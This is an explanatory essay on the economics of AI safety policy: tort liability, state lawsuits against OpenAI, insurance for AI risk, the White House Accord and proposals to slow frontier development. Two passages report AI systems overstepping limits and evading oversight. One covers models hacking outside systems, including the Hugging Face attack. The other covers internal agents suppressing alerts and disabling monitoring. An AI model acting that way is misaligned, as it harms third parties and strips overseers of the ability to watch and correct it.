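The victims would probably get much less than $500 billion, because a disaster would wipe out the expected profits that make up most of a developer's value. After its share sale, Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit came to about 15% of its market value, and lenders would be very unlikely to keep offering credit to a company that had just caused a disaster.

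The law professor Gabriel Weil suggests a way around the judgment-proof problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse, so that companies pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. In the example, the company ignores $45 billion of society's $50 billion expected loss. If the launch has a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident first, a court could add $90 billion to the damages for that accident. The company could afford to pay, and it would now expect to lose about $40 billion from the launch, the same as society's expected net loss.

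A judge would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, which is hard. American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so an accident that did $100 million of harm would normally support less than $1 billion in punitive damages. A catastrophe might also happen without any smaller accident before it.

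### The states against OpenAI

A state's attorney general can sue over harm to the public, which helps when each victim has lost too little to sue individually. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the company and its chief executive "ignored internal and external safety warnings" and put children at risk. The attorney general relied on a law against unfair and deceptive business practices and on older law made by judges, neither of which was written for AI.

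Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The company also faces more than a dozen private suits, and says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". Other states can copy these cases fairly easily. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* says they could also adapt the arguments in an earlier Kentucky complaint to their own consumer and privacy laws.

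California's suit of November 16 goes further because it concerns how OpenAI develops its models as well as what it sells. The state claims that OpenAI knowingly built advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about it (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

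Some reporting supports the word "knowingly". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times investigation that found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, it comes closer to an override than the launch of the flattering chatbot did, though it still matters whether the executives wanted to save time or thought the warnings were wrong. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over the emails that would settle this, and managers who know that have another reason to take warnings seriously.

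California argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning it unreasonably interferes with rights that everyone shares. The same theory worked against companies that had promoted lead paint. Local governments in California didn't have to identify each poisoned child, and three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, but the case took 19 years. Courts elsewhere have been less willing to extend the theory, and in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid maker.

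The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it surrender any profits from the practices the state calls risky. Losing those profits could cost OpenAI far more than compensating victims of one break-in, though this would require estimating how much it had earned by having weak security. Taking away profits also wouldn't be enough to deter companies if most violations went unpunished. A company that gains $100 million by skipping a safety measure, and has a 50% chance of losing that gain in court, is still $50 million better off on average.

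OpenAI complains that California has singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is a weak excuse, because a whole industry can be careless. On that reasoning, an American appeals court in 1932 held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs had none. That case was about negligence rather than nuisance, so it is only a rough guide. OpenAI's complaint has some economic merit, since a suit against one developer gives its rivals an advantage unless they expect to be sued too.

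Lawsuits could also discourage developers from studying their own failures, unless the law requires them to investigate and report. In California's case, Boone reports, the attorney general cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that had looked less carefully, or published less, would have given the state less evidence to use.

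### What boiler insurers did

An insurer that must pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them. In the 19th century, steam boilers often exploded, killing people in factories and on riverboats. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured boilers and sent inspectors to examine them.

Suppose a boiler has a 2% chance each year of an explosion that does $50,000 of damage. The insurer has to charge at least $1,000 a year to cover the expected loss. If a better safety valve would halve the risk, the insurer can offer to cut the premium by $500, and the owner will fit the valve if it costs less than $500 a year. This works even if the owner doesn't understand the physics or worry about explosions.

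Insurance can also make people careless because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this carelessness. An insurer can make clients pay part of each loss, charge risky clients more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. But some insurers don't take these steps, and may underprice risks to win business or help clients hide information that could be used in court.

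Boilers were a good case for insurers because explosions were frequent enough to study. North America had at least 10,000 between 1870 and 1910, so voluntary insurance hadn't solved the problem. Massachusetts introduced strict boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people. An insurer pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe would have no comparable record, and a model it inspected might be obsolete within months.

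### Do insurers cover AI?

Insurers probably covered most small AI losses at the end of 2025, though often unintentionally. Trout reports that brokers expected ordinary business policies to pay for problems such as false answers and copyright violations, because few policies mentioned AI and courts usually read unclear wording in the customer's favour. As losses grew, more insurers wrote exclusions for AI, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared new exclusions for generative AI. A few companies had begun to sell policies that explicitly covered AI.

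Insurance exclusions can encourage caution. A hospital that can't insure a chatbot may decide not to use it, or ask its developer for proof that it is safe. But a developer that can't buy cover may continue to operate uninsured.

Large disasters are mostly uninsured. Trout finds that policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they cap payouts for any one event. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources thought the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover less than 0.01% of the losses from a $5 trillion disaster.

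### The case for compulsory cover

A company that could never pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one, because the insurance would mainly protect other people. Trout therefore thinks governments would have to make such insurance compulsory. He works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund his research.

He estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. If the chance of a disaster is 1%, that much cover costs at least $200 million. Without insurance, a start-up worth $5 billion would face an expected loss of only $50 million, so it would go ahead with a launch that would earn it $150 million. It would not launch if it had to buy the insurance. The $500 billion company would pay the $200 million out of its $10 billion gain and launch anyway.

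Evidence from other industries fits this pattern. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), a study of oil and gas producers in Texas. When the state began requiring insurance, which made it harder for firms to escape liability through bankruptcy, small firms did less environmental damage. They also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

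In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion bill would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups, but he wasn't sure about OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic could now pay that amount from its cash, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Premiums are too small to matter to companies of this size, so compulsory insurance would have to work mainly through what insurers do.

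Trout expected this, and his proposal doesn't depend on the largest developers being unable to pay. He wants one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, to cover the few leading developers for catastrophes. Each developer now has a reason to leave expensive safety research to its rivals, since all of them can use the results. A shared insurer could pay for the research and spread the cost. It could also inspect every developer, and none could avoid scrutiny by switching to a less strict insurer. Trout would not let a company meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it owns outright, because the company would then be inspecting itself.

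The American nuclear industry already has a similar system. Each operator must buy insurance for the first $500 million of damage from an accident. If the damage is greater, all the operators must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. An operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' reactors. But the law also limits the industry's liability to that total, so victims of a worse accident would depend on Congress for the rest.

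AI developers who formed a mutual insurer would be both its owners and its customers, and they might all prefer lenient inspections, a problem that Trout's case has to overcome. Fear of paying for one another's disasters would give them a reason to want stricter inspections, but only for losses up to the coverage limit.

### What the White House Accord requires

Liability and insurance make a developer pay for more of the harm it causes. They do less about its fear of losing to a rival, which a rule for every competitor could address. The nearest thing the United States has is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection:

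- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find

In December the government and the companies agreed on deadlines. The companies have until December 31 to set up the internal teams and hire auditors. Standards for the controls and board reviews are due in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told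 reporters it was only "a start".

The audits could still change what managers do. A chief executive can ignore a worried engineer more easily than a written report that has also gone to the board. If an AI system later hurt someone, the victim's lawyer could use the audit to show what managers had known, and the January standards to argue that the company had fallen short of normal care. A company that advertised its audits and then skipped them might face the kind of deception claim that California has made against OpenAI. So the courts could give the Accord some force, though this is untested.

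Its biggest omission is a limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue under it. Each company will also choose and pay its own auditor, as banks did with the rating agencies.

### Two attempts to slow everyone down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. The letter binds nobody, but it could make a later agreement possible, since developers have little reason to slow down if they can't tell whether their rivals have. Employees gave up very little by signing, though many of them presumably own shares that a slower industry could make less valuable.

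In September Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies, joint control of the pace of AI development by democratic governments and industry, and talks with China. In a November essay he turned these proposals into five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower development of the most advanced AI. He suggested letting the government block risky training and requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

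The wait would matter more as AI research got faster. Suppose a developer needs four months to build each generation of models, and the rule adds two and a half months. Its output would fall from three generations a year to just under two. If AI later cut the work to one month, the rule would reduce the developer's output from 12 generations a year to three or four. The actual slowdown would be smaller, because older models could keep working during the wait.

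A common wait would also cost each developer fewer customers than stopping alone, since its rivals would have to wait too.

| Measure | Incentive it would change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Ignoring harm to outsiders, up to the value of the company | The race, and harm too large for the company to pay for |
| Compulsory insurance | Taking large risks with few assets; leaving safety research to rivals | Disasters too large to insure |
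| White House Accord | Overlooking or hiding a known fault | The gain from being first |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | None until governments act, though it could make restraint easier to check | Everything else for now |
| Amodei's proposals | Rushing to use each model to build the next; competing on speed | Rivals in countries without the rule |

None of Amodei's proposals is law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, though the White House might not welcome it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

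### Who would gain from the rules?

Sacks dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. The worry is reasonable, because if audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of revenue at a company with Anthropic's recent sales but half at a start-up with $100 million in revenue.

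A law can exempt small companies, as California's SB 53 partly does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company could train a dangerous model before it had enough customers to reach that threshold, so it would be better to base the heaviest duties on what a model can do.

The speed limit fits the accusation less well than the audits do. It would first slow the company with the strongest model, and those just behind could use the time to catch up. That would be an odd rule for Amodei to request if he wanted only to protect Anthropic's lead. But it could also help Anthropic if a rival were about to overtake it, so his motives are hard to judge from the proposal alone. Boomhower's results suggest that a rule can favour large companies and still reduce harm. It matters more whether the law makes AI safer by enough to justify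 having fewer competitors.

Companies could also capture regulation by supporting a weak national law that overrides stronger state ones. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium on state AI laws. If a national law blocked suits like California's and replaced them with voluntary audits, developers would face less legal risk than they do now.

### Rivals abroad

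An American rule wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, and an American victim would struggle to collect damages from one. Suppose the best foreign developer is six months behind, and a wait sets American companies back two and a half months per generation. If the foreign developer kept its old pace, it would take the lead within three generations.

If American companies slowed down, China might slow down too, because companies that are behind learn partly by copying the leader and need advanced chips to train their models. Amodei therefore wants the United States to keep its limits on chip exports while it negotiates with China. The limits would protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they could also make China less willing to agree to one. He also welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline on which the two countries could report AI incidents, though this wouldn't limit how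 fast either country builds AI.
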